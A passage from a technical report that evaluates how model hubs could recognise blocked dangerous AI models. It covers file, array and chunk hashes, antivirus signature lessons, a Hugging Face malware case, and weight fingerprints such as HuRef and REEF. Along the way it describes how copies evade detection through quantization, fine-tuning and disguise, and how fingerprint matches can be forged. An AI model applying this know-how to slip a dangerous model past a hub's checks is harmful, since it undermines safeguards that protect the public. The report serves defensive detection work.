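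Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice as many. A difference that large is possible because uploaders don't have to say where a model came from. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8% of them. More than half of the most downloaded fifth lacked it. Some of the existing information is wrong because users copy it from other repositories. Counts based on this information probably miss many derivatives.

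Quantized versions are hard to count for a similar reason. Hugging Face has no single label for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen. If this second-hand figure is right, conversions make up almost a fifth of the counted derivatives, and an operator couldn't get most of their hashes by asking the original developer.

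People also modify models that are already modified. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two derivations away from the original.

The Qwen and Google figures cover whole families, and a single listed model will usually have far fewer derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which studied 1.86 million models, reports 146 derivatives for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example. A model built for a harmful purpose probably has fewer still, because fewer people want it and hubs may remove the copies. An operator could search for a few dozen copies by hand and hash each one, but would still need a way to recognise new ones.

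### Hashing each array

A weight file's header gives the position of every array, so a program can hash the arrays one at a time and ignore the rest of the file. *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool that comes with llama.cpp, does this for GGUF files. It can also hash all the arrays together, and editing the metadata does not change the result. According to its manual page (Debian, *llama-gguf-hash*, 2026), the tool supports SHA-256 and can compare a file with a saved list of hashes.

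An array's hash stays the same when someone edits the file's metadata, reorders the arrays, or splits the file without dividing that array. If someone fine-tunes only part of a model, the hashes of the unchanged arrays still match.

Wang and colleagues measured how much data repeats at each level in their sample of 1,742 repositories, about 20 TB in total. They wanted to save storage space, but the same figures show how much data a hash list could match at each level.

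| What they hashed | Repeated data | Distinct hashes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 3.8% | 5,683 | 6,503 MB/s |
| Layers (groups of arrays) | 7.5% | 63,878 | 1,290 MB/s |
| Arrays | 11.1% | 452,109 | 1,350 MB/s |
| Chunks | 12.1% | 221,818,920 | 52 MB/s |

Hashing each array separately found almost three times as much repeated data as hashing whole files. Hashing by layer found less than hashing by array because one changed array gives the whole layer a new hash. A 16 GB model takes about 2.5 seconds to hash as a single file and about 12 seconds to hash by array. Both times are short compared with the upload, which may take several minutes.

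The method fails for any array in which even one number has changed, so rounding or fine-tuning the whole model defeats it. Developers also often add words to a language model's vocabulary when they fine-tune it. This enlarges the array that holds the vocabulary and gives it a new hash, even if the old part is identical.

Array hashes also make false matches more likely, because related models share arrays. In this invented example, each letter and number stands for one array's hash:

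```
               base model   listed model   harmless relative
vocabulary     a1           a1             a1
layer 1        b1           b1             b7
layer 2        c1           c5             c8
output         d1           d5             d1
```

If the operator lists all four arrays of the dangerous model, the base model matches on two of them and the harmless relative on one. Listing only c5 and d5 avoids both false matches. The operator should therefore remove every array that also occurs in the base model or in other public models, and ignore arrays that could be identical by coincidence, such as one of all zeros.

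If all the remaining arrays match, the upload contains the listed weights and the hub can treat it as a copy. If only some match, a person should review the upload, because the uploader may have fine-tuned the listed model further or copied part of it into another model, and the result may no longer be dangerous.

Recording which hash produced each match would also help estimate how many altered copies get past a hub that uses only file hashes, which was not possible from Civitai's figures. Uploads that match on arrays but not on the whole file are altered copies that an exact file hash would have missed, so counting them gives a minimum for that number.

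### Hashing chunks

Storage systems often divide files into small chunks and hash each one, so that they can store repeated chunks only once. If the chunks have a fixed length, adding one word to a file's header shifts everything after it and changes every later chunk, so the system can no longer match those chunks to the copies it already has.

Content-defined chunking avoids the problem. A program moves along the file and computes a quick code from the last few bytes at each position. It ends a chunk wherever the code has a certain pattern. Since the cuts depend on nearby bytes, they move with the data. An added word changes the chunk around it and perhaps the next one, but the later chunks keep their hashes.

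Hashing chunks can match most of an enlarged vocabulary array, which hashing whole arrays can't. But in the test by Wang and colleagues, chunking raised the share of data found to be repeated only from 11.1% to 12.1%, and was about 26 times slower. Chunking the 16 GB model would take around five minutes. At the average sizes in the test, that model has about 385 arrays or 188,000 chunks. For a list of 1,000 such models, the SHA-256 codes would take up about 12 MB for arrays and 6 GB for chunks.

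A chunk averages only 85 KB, so the operator would also have to remove many more pieces that occur in harmless models. Array hashing is the better choice for a new list, but chunk hashes may still be worth using on a hub that already computes them for storage, as Hugging Face does.

Chunking fails at the same point as array hashing. Quantization and full fine-tuning change numbers throughout the file, so few or no chunks survive.

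### Hashing a standard form

Two files can contain the same numbers and still have different array hashes, because the bytes depend on how a file stores each number. The weight 0.5 takes up 2 bytes in a 16-bit file and 4 bytes in a 32-bit one, although its value is exactly the same. A program can remove such differences before it computes the hash:

1. Read the arrays from all parts of the model and discard the metadata.
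2. Translate the array names into one naming scheme, since safetensors and GGUF files usually name the same array differently. Undo any rearrangement of numbers that a known converter makes.
3. Sort the arrays by name.
4. Write every number as a 32-bit value. This loses nothing if the original has 16 bits.
5. Hash the names, shapes and numbers together.

The tool `gguf-checksum` already does part of this. It hashes a sorted version of the file, so the order of arrays and other fields does not affect the result, according to its directory page, Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*. Wang and colleagues found that order does vary in practice, with many safetensors files listing their arrays alphabetically instead of in the base model's order.

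A hub that hashes a full standard form can recognise a model after a metadata edit, a split or a lossless conversion between formats. The program that produces this form needs maintenance, because developers keep inventing model designs and naming schemes, and each one needs its own translation rules. If the program translates a new design incorrectly, the hub will miss copies without any warning. The separate array hashes are therefore worth keeping as well, because they don't depend on names.

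Converting a model from 32 bits to 16 loses information, but the operator can prepare for this by rounding the listed model to both common 16-bit number types, FP16 and BF16, and recording a hash of each result. This should work because rounding to these types normally follows a fixed rule.

Rounding every model very coarsely before hashing it does not make quantized copies match the original, because some weights always lie close to a rounding boundary. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.149 becomes 1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 2. Suppose a slight change to the model pushes only one weight in a million across a boundary. In a model with 8 billion weights, 8,000 of the rounded numbers will differ, and a single difference is enough to produce an unrelated SHA-256 hash. Recognising such copies requires a measure of how close two sets of weights are, as perceptual hashes provide for pictures.

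### Listing converted copies in advance

An operator can also make the likely quantized copies itself and record their hashes before anyone uploads them. This takes little work for one model. Kurt produced each of the 13 versions with a single command, changing only the format name. The 13 files together would take up about 69 GB, and the operator could delete each one after hashing it.

Some quantized copies may already be online. *GGUF Index*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, searches Hugging Face for GGUF files and links their SHA-256 hashes to their addresses, so that people can identify a file on their own computer. A blocklist operator could build a similar index to find conversions of each listed model. The operator would have to search by name and description as well as by stated base model, because many repositories don't state one.

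Preparing hashes in advance works only if the operator's conversion gives the same bytes as a stranger's. For simple formats such as Q4_0, the arithmetic is fixed, so the same program version with the same input and settings should produce the same integers. Kurt recorded the exact version of llama.cpp but did not test whether repeated runs give identical files. There are several reasons to expect differences between users:

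- A new version of the program may write different metadata or choose the scales differently. Kurt notes that llama.cpp's formats develop through continual changes by its community.
- Some methods, including GPTQ, use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Two people with different samples can get different integers.
- Different processors may add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit of a result and occasionally tip a weight into the next integer.
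- One user may start from the 32-bit original and another from a 16-bit copy.

Before relying on conversion to produce the same hashes each time, the operator should test it. The operator can convert one harmless model twice on the same computer, then on a different computer and with an older version of the program, and compare both the file hashes and the array hashes. If only the file hashes differ, the cause is probably metadata or the order of the arrays, and recording array hashes solves the problem. If the array hashes also differ, that format is poorly suited to advance listing.

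Array hashes may also reduce the number of conversions an operator has to make. Wang and colleagues examined a 191 GB repository with GGUF versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. Removing repeated arrays shrank it to 93 GB, probably because several formats store some of the same arrays in the same way. A version the operator never made could therefore still match on some of its arrays.

Covering 13 formats and four program versions takes 52 conversions for each listed model, or 52,000 for a list of 1,000 models. The operator could start with the few formats that people download most and add others when hubs report copies that the check missed. The list will still miss most conversions that depend on sample text, as well as any copy that somebody fine-tuned or merged before quantizing it.

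## What antivirus signatures show about files that change

Antivirus products recognise malicious programs (malware) by signatures, and malware writers change their files so that the signatures stop matching. The history of those signatures gives some idea of how a list of models would fare against altered copies.

### How signatures work

*File hash signatures*, part of the manual for the free antivirus program ClamAV, describes file hashes as the easiest signatures to create, but useful only against malware that doesn't change.

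A byte pattern is a short piece of a malicious file that the scanner looks for inside other files. It can include wildcards, which match any value. In this invented pattern, each pair of characters is one byte and `??` is a wildcard:

```
pattern    4D 1F ?? 88 C0
file A     ... 4D 1F 02 88 C0 ...    match
file B     ... 4D 1F E7 88 C0 ...    match
file C     ... 4D 1F 02 88 C1 ...    no match
```

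Other wildcards in ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* allow gaps of varying length or any of several byte strings, so one pattern can match many versions of a file.

A rule combines patterns. YARA's *Writing YARA rules* explains the format that many analysts use, in which a rule usually has a set of strings and a condition that is either true or false for each file:

```
rule InventedExample
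{
    strings:
        $message = "your files are locked"
        $code = { 4D 1F ?? 88 C0 }
    condition:
        $message and $code
}
```

Changing `and` to `or` would catch more versions, but also more harmless files. NVISO's *Hunting with YARA rules and ClamAV* (2017) describes a rule meant to find suspicious Word documents by looking for two words in their macros (small programs inside a document). ClamAV applied the rule to every type of file, so an ordinary e-mail containing both words could also match.

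### How far changing files weakened hashes

Copies of polymorphic malware look different but do the same thing. One common way to make such copies is packing, in which a tool compresses or encrypts the program and adds code that restores it when the file runs. Packing the same program again with a different key produces a file with a new hash.

*Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect with data from users of Norton antivirus. In 2012, 75% of known malware files appeared on only one computer, and by 2015, 86% did. Adding such a file's hash to a list protects nobody else. Two of the four authors worked for Symantec, which ran the Norton programme that supplied the data.

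These percentages understate how well hashes worked, because a single malware family (a group of related malicious files) can produce a huge number of files. Li and colleagues also looked at 800 families. About 31% appeared only as one-off files, and they produced over 80% of all one-off malware. Another 60% appeared only as files found on several computers, and these accounted for many of the detections. Hashes therefore still worked against most families, even though they no longer worked against most files.

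In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues examined why copies of the same malware differ. They divided 66,160 Windows malware files from 743 families into their parts, such as headers, code and images. In 454 families, the files had no part in common. Only 95 families varied for a single reason, so removing one kind of change before hashing would not be enough to make the hashes match in most families.

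It would still help with some files. Many had extra data at the end, which Windows ignores when it loads a program. After the researchers removed this data, 28% of the files had the same hash as at least one other file. Hashing a model's arrays without the metadata works in a similar way.

Shortening the files also made one hash match files from 12 different families, because the researchers had removed the malicious content and left a standard template from the archive program 7-Zip. Listing that hash would also block harmless archives made with the same template, just as listing an array from a popular base model would block harmless models that share it.

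### What the industry added, and what it costs

Generic signatures are patterns or rules that cover a whole family of malware. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) studied a year of reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with up to 70 antivirus programs. In late 2021, VirusTotal received about a million new files a day. On the first scan, 47% of them were flagged by at least one program, and the paper attributes this to signatures for earlier malware.

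Over the whole year, about 600,000 files passed every scanner at first and were later flagged by at least four. They made up only 0.3% of the new files, but this is probably an underestimate because the researchers had just one report for most files. A single antivirus program would also miss more files than 70 programs do together. To maintain this coverage, analysts have to continually write new patterns and check them against harmless software.

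Fuzzy hashes give similar codes to files with similar bytes. *SIREN* (2025) explains how one of them, ssdeep, computes a short code for each content-defined chunk of a file and joins the codes together. To compare two files, it counts the changes needed to turn one string of codes into the other:

```
listed file    K7pQxM2v
upload         K7pRxM2v    one character differs
```

It then converts the count into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means practically identical. TLSH, another fuzzy hash, gives a distance instead, so 0 is an exact match, according to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025). As with perceptual hashes, the operator has to choose a threshold.

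Fuzzy hashes can understate or overstate how similar two files are. In *Beyond Precision and Recall* (2018), Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti found cases where changing one instruction in a program reduced the similarity score to zero. They also found that ssdeep, the usual choice for sharing information about malware, performed worse than its alternatives. Vitale and colleagues found that TLSH reduced the number of families with nothing in common from 454 to about 20, but partly because it treated small headers as similar when important fields differed.

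Scanners can also run a suspicious file in isolation. An emulator imitates a computer long enough for a packed program to unpack itself, so the scanner can check the original code. This takes far more computing than hashing, and a file that does nothing suspicious may still be dangerous. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) examined the files one security company collected in a day. Many showed no malicious behaviour when run in isolation. Some of these were harmless, but others were damaged or needed missing components.

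Reputation systems rate a file by where it has appeared before. The antivirus program sends the file's hash to a central service, which may have records showing, for example, that the file is common on badly infected computers. This fails the first time a file appears, and rarity alone is poor evidence of danger, since Li and colleagues counted 80 harmless one-off files for every malicious one.

The researchers trained a classifier that found 92% of the malicious one-off files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. For 100 malicious and 8,000 harmless files, those rates would mean 92 correct detections and 112 false alarms. They therefore filtered out obviously harmless files first.

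An allow list instead permits only files known to be safe, but most files are not known to be either safe or dangerous. In Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail*, over 83% of downloaded software files were still unclassified two years after they first appeared. A company described in *Lens on the Endpoint* had approved only 6.5% of the 1.8 million program files on its computers, so blocking the rest would have stopped most of its software.

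### Android malware on Hugging Face

In January 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported that attackers had used Hugging Face to distribute malware for Android phones. Stahie (2026), in *Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT*, announced the findings, and Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* gives the details. The file was an app, not a model, but the case shows what a hub faces when an uploader keeps changing a file:

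1. People installed a supposed security app called TrustBastion, probably after an advertisement told them their phone was infected.
2. The app asked for an update and downloaded a second app from a dataset repository on Hugging Face.
3. The second app asked for permissions that let it watch the screen, and it showed fake login pages to steal passwords.

The attackers produced a new build of the second app about every 15 minutes. The builds all did the same thing but had small differences, which Bitdefender thinks were meant to avoid hash matching. After about 29 days, the repository had more than 6,000 commits (saved changes), or about one every seven minutes, so either some commits were not new builds or the attackers sometimes worked faster.

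If an analyst had added each build's hash to the list an hour after the build appeared, the attackers would already have released about four newer builds. The download link always led to a file with the same name, so new victims would have received the latest build, whose hash was not yet on the list.

Hugging Face says it scans all uploads with ClamAV, but the repository stayed online for over a month. It disappeared at the end of December 2025, and another soon appeared with the same code under the name Premium Club. Hugging Face removed the malware quickly after Bitdefender contacted the company.

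Bitdefender says its phone security product recognised the builds by their behaviour, such as the permissions they requested and how they communicated. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because the attackers changed the file without changing what it did.

Hugging Face could also have noticed the uploads without recognising any build, because a dataset repository that contains an Android app and changes every few minutes is unusual. A hub that uses a list of model hashes could also look for users who repeatedly replace large files or return under new names after a removal.

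### How well the comparison fits models

Most antivirus methods have a rough equivalent for models:

| Antivirus method | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Hash of each weight file |
| Hash without the appended data | Hash of the arrays without the metadata |
| Byte pattern | Hashes of arrays found only in the listed model |
| Fuzzy hash | Measure of how close two sets of weights are |
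| Running the file in isolation | Testing the model before publication |
| Watching behaviour on the victim's device | None |
| Reputation | History of the account and of the base model |

The most important difference between malware and dangerous models is that hubs have no equivalent of an antivirus program on the user's computer. Malware runs on the computer of a victim who wants to stop it, so an antivirus program can still act if the file gets past the first check. Someone who downloads a dangerous model usually wants it and runs it on their own hardware, so they have no reason to install software that would watch or block it. A hub therefore can't fall back on the method that Bitdefender credits with catching the Android app.

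A hub can test a model by running it before publishing it, but this is harder than running a program in isolation. Malware often acts on its own, while a model only responds to input, so the tester has to think of requests that would expose dangerous behavior. Large models also need expensive hardware.

Malware and model weights both have to keep working after they are changed, but this limits changes to models less. Changing the wrong instruction can break a program, so malware writers often leave the code alone and pack it. The packed program has to restore the original code when it runs, which gives a scanner another chance to recognise it. A moderately quantized model loses little of its ability and is never restored to the original weights, so a hub doesn't get another chance to recognise them.

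Ordinary fuzzy hashes are unlikely to solve this. The main part of an ssdeep hash has at most 64 characters, so each character would represent at least 250 MB of a 16 GB model, and quantizing the model changes all of those chunks. TLSH may have the opposite weakness of matching unrelated models. It summarises how often short byte patterns occur, and these frequencies could be similar in any models that store their weights in the same number type. Similarity measures designed for model weights are a better starting point.

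Hubs have an advantage over antivirus companies because they can require weight files to be in a format they can read, and few legitimate uploaders would mind. An antivirus program can't block every packed file, since harmless programs are often packed too, for example to prevent copying.

There are also far fewer model files. VirusTotal received about as many new files in three days as Hugging Face had model repositories in March 2026. Replacing a model every 15 minutes would also be slow and expensive. The Android app was 4.8 MB, so 96 builds a day came to less than half a gigabyte. The same schedule for a 16 GB model would mean uploading about 1.5 TB a day. This is less of an obstacle for adapters, which can be small.

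### What to expect from a model list

Exact hashes should keep blocking uploads of unchanged copies of listed files. Most malware families still reused files after polymorphism became common, and Civitai has stopped several hundred upload attempts. Hashing a 16 GB model takes only seconds, so the check is worth having even if it catches only a minority of copies.

That minority may shrink as uploaders learn about the list. The number of files alone is a poor measure of this change, because one person with an automatic tool can create thousands. Counting the listed models that reappear, the accounts involved and the downloads before removal would give operators a better idea of how much harm gets through.

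Antivirus data also supports sharing lists between hubs. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared the malware on VirusTotal with files seen on the computers of one large security company's customers. Only 1.2–1.8% of the VirusTotal malware was also seen on those computers. Hubs may overlap more, since people often copy popular models from one to another, but no single hub is likely to see every dangerous model.

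The comparison with malware is of little use for estimating how many copies of a listed model people will alter. Malware writers change files mainly to avoid detection or analysis, while most people who quantize a model just want it to run on their computer. A list of model hashes could therefore miss many copies even before anyone tries to evade it.

Antivirus signatures also don't help a hub decide whether to block a listed model's descendants. Files in one malware family usually share harmful code, which an analyst can find and read. But nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a descendant's weights, so the hub would have to test the model.

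## Recognising altered copies from their weights

Two kinds of methods measure how similar two sets of weights are, so they can recognise altered copies that exact hashes miss. Perceptual hashes turn a model into a short code that stays similar when the weights change slightly, as PhotoDNA does for pictures. Lineage fingerprints compare models in more detail to test whether they are related.

Sun and colleagues distinguish fingerprints, which rely on properties a model already has, from watermarks, which a developer has to plant in the model. Watermarks are of little use for a blocklist because few people who make a dangerous model would mark it to help hubs remove it.

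### Perceptual hashes of whole models

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, describe what they believe is the first perceptual hash for neural networks. It works on convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images:

1. The software selects the most important weights and ignores the rest.
2. It divides these weights into segments and measures how far the numbers in each segment depart from a bell curve.
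3. It turns the measurements into a binary code of fixed length.

Two models with similar codes are probably copies. The usual measure of similarity is again the Hamming distance. Chen and colleagues reported good results on a library of 3,565 models.

The second step assumes that a network's weights roughly follow a bell curve, which depends on how somebody trained it. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, therefore replaced it with two statistics that don't need this assumption:

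```
skewness = average of ((x − μ) / σ)³
kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴
```

Here *x* is a weight, μ is the average of its segment and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Skewness measures how lopsided the weights' distribution is, and kurtosis grows when a few weights are extreme. The method uses only the largest sixteenth of the weights, adds a description of the network's design and produces a 484-bit code. Two models match if fewer than 32% of the bits differ, and the bits for the weights count more than those for the design.

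Yang and Chen tested eight small image networks. They retrained six of them on a different set of pictures, and all six still matched their originals. Networks also matched after pruning, which removes the least important weights, as long as it removed less than 70% of the network's weights.

The results for unrelated networks are less reassuring. The closest pair differed in about 35% of bits, just above the threshold, and all eight networks had different designs. Yang and Chen report no comparison between separately trained networks of the same design. Their hash also matched networks trained to imitate the originals, which had the same design but copied no weights. These matches may partly reflect the shared design, in which case the hash would match many unrelated models on a hub.

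*Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to compute the code from both a model's weights and its design. The network recognised all the fine-tuned and pruned copies in the test. It wrongly matched 2.69% of unrelated models, which is fewer than the 9.50% matched by an earlier method but still far too many for a large hub.

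### Hashing adapters

Adapters for image generators need a different method because most of their numbers are close to zero. He, Chen and colleagues, in *LoRA-Hash*, found that removing many of the small numbers hardly affected the pictures, while removing a few of the largest ruined them. Their hash therefore uses only the extremes:

1. It multiplies the adapter's thin arrays to get the full change that the adapter makes to each layer of the base model.
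2. It rescales each layer so that the numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This cancels out differences in the adapter's strength.
3. It joins the layers into one sequence and cuts the sequence into equal segments.
4. It finds the largest and smallest number in each segment.
5. It writes a 1 if a segment's largest number is greater than the next segment's, and a 0 if not. It then does the same with the smallest numbers.

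Here are the largest numbers from five segments of an invented adapter and a slightly altered copy:

```
segment          1     2     3     4     5
original        6.1   4.8   7.3   5.2   5.9
altered copy    6.0   4.9   7.1   5.3   5.8

code for both   1     0     1     0
```

Every number has changed, but the code has not.

Two adapters match if their codes differ in no more than about 4% of bits. If each bit were set by a coin toss, the chance of a false match would be below one in a million for codes of at least 128 bits. He et al. warn that the real rate is higher, because adapters for the same base model share patterns.

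They tested the method on 500 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters from Civitai. They made 11 altered copies of each adapter that still produced nearly the same pictures. They also ran a stress test in which copies were harder to tell from other adapters. The table gives the share of copies each method found with its threshold set to falsely match 0.1% of other adapters.

| Method | Main test | Stress test |
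|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Hash | 99.4% | 50.6% |
| Hash by Chen and colleagues | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| Hash by Liu and colleagues | 70.5% | 26.5% |
| Hash by Yang and Chen | 23.3% | 31.3% |

Results depend on who runs the test and on which models. Yang and Chen's method beat the original hash in their own experiments but did much worse in this comparison. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were designed for whole image networks. An operator should test any method on the kinds of file it plans to list before relying on published figures.

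He and colleagues also left out an important case by assuming that a copier would not fine-tune the adapter further. Their figures therefore apply to disguised copies but not to descendants.

LoRA-Hash might help recognise adapters merged into a base model. If the hub knows the base model, it can subtract the base weights from the upload to recover the adapter's changes. The rescaling in step 2 would then cancel out the strength of the merge. Rounding could make the recovered changes less accurate, so this would need its own test.

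LoRA-Hash is fast enough to use, taking 118 milliseconds per adapter compared with 168 for SHA-256. According to He and colleagues, Civitai currently uses SHA-256, which supports the earlier assumption that Civitai's list catches only exact copies.

### Comparing language models by their weights

The simplest way to compare two language models of the same design is to treat each one's weights as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity:

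```
cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

The top part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the numbers have the same proportions, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated.

Ordinary quantization barely affects this measure. In the earlier rounding example, the original and rounded lists of four weights have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

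Someone can reorder a model's weights without changing how it behaves. Suppose part of a model computes 2 × 3 + 5 × 1. Swapping the two terms still gives 11, but the stored lists (2, 5) and (3, 1) become (5, 2) and (1, 3). A program that compares the lists position by position could then miss that one model is a copy of the other.

HuRef, a fingerprint from 2024, avoids this by multiplying certain arrays together so that the order cancels out. It then computes the cosine similarity of the products. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef can also turn the products into an image so that people can compare models by eye.

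### Comparing internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, give two models the same 200 questions and compare their activations in one layer. They use a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

```
CKA(X, Y)  = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))
HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)²
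```

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row for each of the *m* questions. K_X is a table of how similarly the first model responds to each pair of questions, and K_Y is the same table for the second model. H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. A high CKA means both models treat the same questions as similar to each other.

The calculation is easier to see with one activation per question. In that case, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation:

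```
question         1     2     3
listed model     2     0    -2
upload A         1     0    -1     CKA = 1
upload B         1    -2     1     CKA = 0
```

Upload A has smaller numbers than the listed model but the same pattern. Upload B has a different pattern.

The order of the activations doesn't affect K_X, and the two models can have different numbers of them, so REEF can compare a model with a smaller version made by removing parts. K_X also makes a list easier to share, because an entry needs only this table. With 200 questions, the table has 40,000 numbers, however large the model is, and a hub could use it to check for a dangerous model without having a copy of that model.

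Zhang and colleagues mainly tested relatives of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. These included a 4-bit quantized copy. In the layer they chose, models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.997 to the original, while unrelated models averaged 0.222. They also compared REEF with HuRef on heavier changes. The table gives the amounts of fine-tuning in tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes.

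| Model | Change | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | fine-tuning, 5 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| WizardMath | fine-tuning, 1.8 billion tokens | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | fine-tuning, 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Llemma | fine-tuning, 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Wanda-Llama-2 | pruning individual weights | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B | removing whole parts, then more training | 0.351 | 0.968 |
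| EvoLLM-JP | merging three models (lowest of three scores) | 0.999 | 0.937 |

REEF's score stayed above 0.9 throughout, while HuRef's fell after very long fine-tuning or the removal of whole parts. Most people who alter a listed model will do far less. Fine-tuning on hundreds of billions of tokens is extremely expensive, and HuRef still worked after fine-tuning on 1.8 billion.

Some of the numbers in this comparison look wrong. For a model called FuseLLM, a direct comparison of the weights gave a similarity of 0.9997 to Llama-2-7B, but the HuRef score was only 0.10. HuRef should not fail on nearly identical weights, so Zhang and colleagues' version of it may have had a fault. Three REEF scores for another model, FuseChat, also match those for three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The main finding doesn't depend on these results, but the comparison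 probably makes HuRef look worse than it is.

REEF also takes more work, because the hub has to run each upload on suitable hardware, with software that supports the model's design. The threshold depends on the questions used. The gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 with questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, but only about 0.5 with ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Every hub that uses the list would therefore need to use the same questions.

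### Testing for a common origin

To interpret a similarity score, an operator needs to know how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical test. Training normally starts from random weights, and the test checks whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the models did start separately.

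The test relies on hidden units, the rows of an array that each compute one number inside a layer. If one model descends from another, unit 1 should still resemble unit 1, unit 2 should resemble unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models, the most similar units should be in random positions. The software finds the best overall pairing of units and then computes the Spearman correlation between their positions:

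```
r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))
```

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between two paired units. An invented layer with five units could give these results:

```
unit in listed model      1   2   3   4   5
partner in upload A       1   2   3   5   4     sum of d² = 2      r = 0.9
partner in upload B       4   1   5   2   3     sum of d² = 22     r = −0.1
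```

The software converts *r* into a p-value and combines the results from all layers. Real layers have thousands of units, so the evidence quickly becomes overwhelming.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values around 10<sup>−308</sup>, the smallest number the software could handle. The related models included Llemma, whose fine-tuning had reduced the HuRef score to 0.226. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

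They then trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not wrongly flag them as related. REEF's published comparisons don't cover this case, because its unrelated models also differed in training data.

The exact p-values require that the models have the same design and that nobody has reordered the units after training. A second version of the test drops these conditions. It pairs units according to their activations in two connected parts of a layer, then checks whether the two pairings agree. This version separated all 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used to build a smaller one. Its results behave like p-values in experiments, but no proof guarantees that they always will.

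Both versions require the listed model's weights or activations. The organisation that keeps the list could run the test on behalf of hubs, so that it doesn't have to send them a dangerous model.

### Newer fingerprints

Several recent methods use singular values, which measure how strongly an array stretches its inputs in different directions. These values stay the same if someone reorders the array's rows or columns. *SELF* (2025) uses the singular values of the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses those of a different part of the model.

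The 2026 method perfectly separated related from unrelated models among 29 pairs, but so did an adapted version of HuRef. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, based on the internal patterns a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In a test, this method named the correct base model for all 48 derived models, as did HuRef and REEF. Two methods that rely on secret answers planted in advance succeeded in only 52.1% and 58.3% of cases.

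These perfect scores give little evidence of which method is best, because the tests were too easy to separate the methods. The 48 models came from only six base families, so each method had to choose the right family from a short list. A hub, by contrast, has to compare an upload with every listed model and rule out nearly all of them. A fingerprint based on refusals also seems risky for this purpose, since people who want a dangerous model often remove its refusals.

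For a new list, I would consider more than accuracy when choosing between these methods. HuRef and the singular-value methods need only the weights, so a hub can use them without running the model. REEF is more useful when somebody has changed the model's size.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

Attempts to hide a model's origin have had mixed success in published tests. When He and colleagues allowed false matches with 1% of unrelated adapters, none of their four kinds of disguise got past LoRA-Hash. The most effective kind got past Chen and colleagues' hash 89% of the time. In the stress test, however, about half the copies escaped LoRA-Hash.

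Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to escape REEF made it unusable. Zhu and colleagues tried 32 times to disguise a relative of Llama 2, but the second version of their test recognised it every time. They also found changes that hide a model from HuRef but not from that test.

Most of these figures come from the people who invented the method being tested, and they may not have looked for the best attack. Companies had used PhotoDNA for about 17 years before Deryck and colleagues published attacks on it that nearly always worked. An operator should expect determined people to find ways around a model fingerprint once hubs start to use it.

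The opposite problem is forging a match between unrelated models. *SELF* reports that an attacker could make HuRef give Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-7B a high similarity score without altering either one. Someone could use a forged match to get a competitor's model blocked. Hubs and list operators should therefore compute fingerprints themselves, with fixed settings, and never accept a similarity score from the person who reports a model.

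### Checking millions of models

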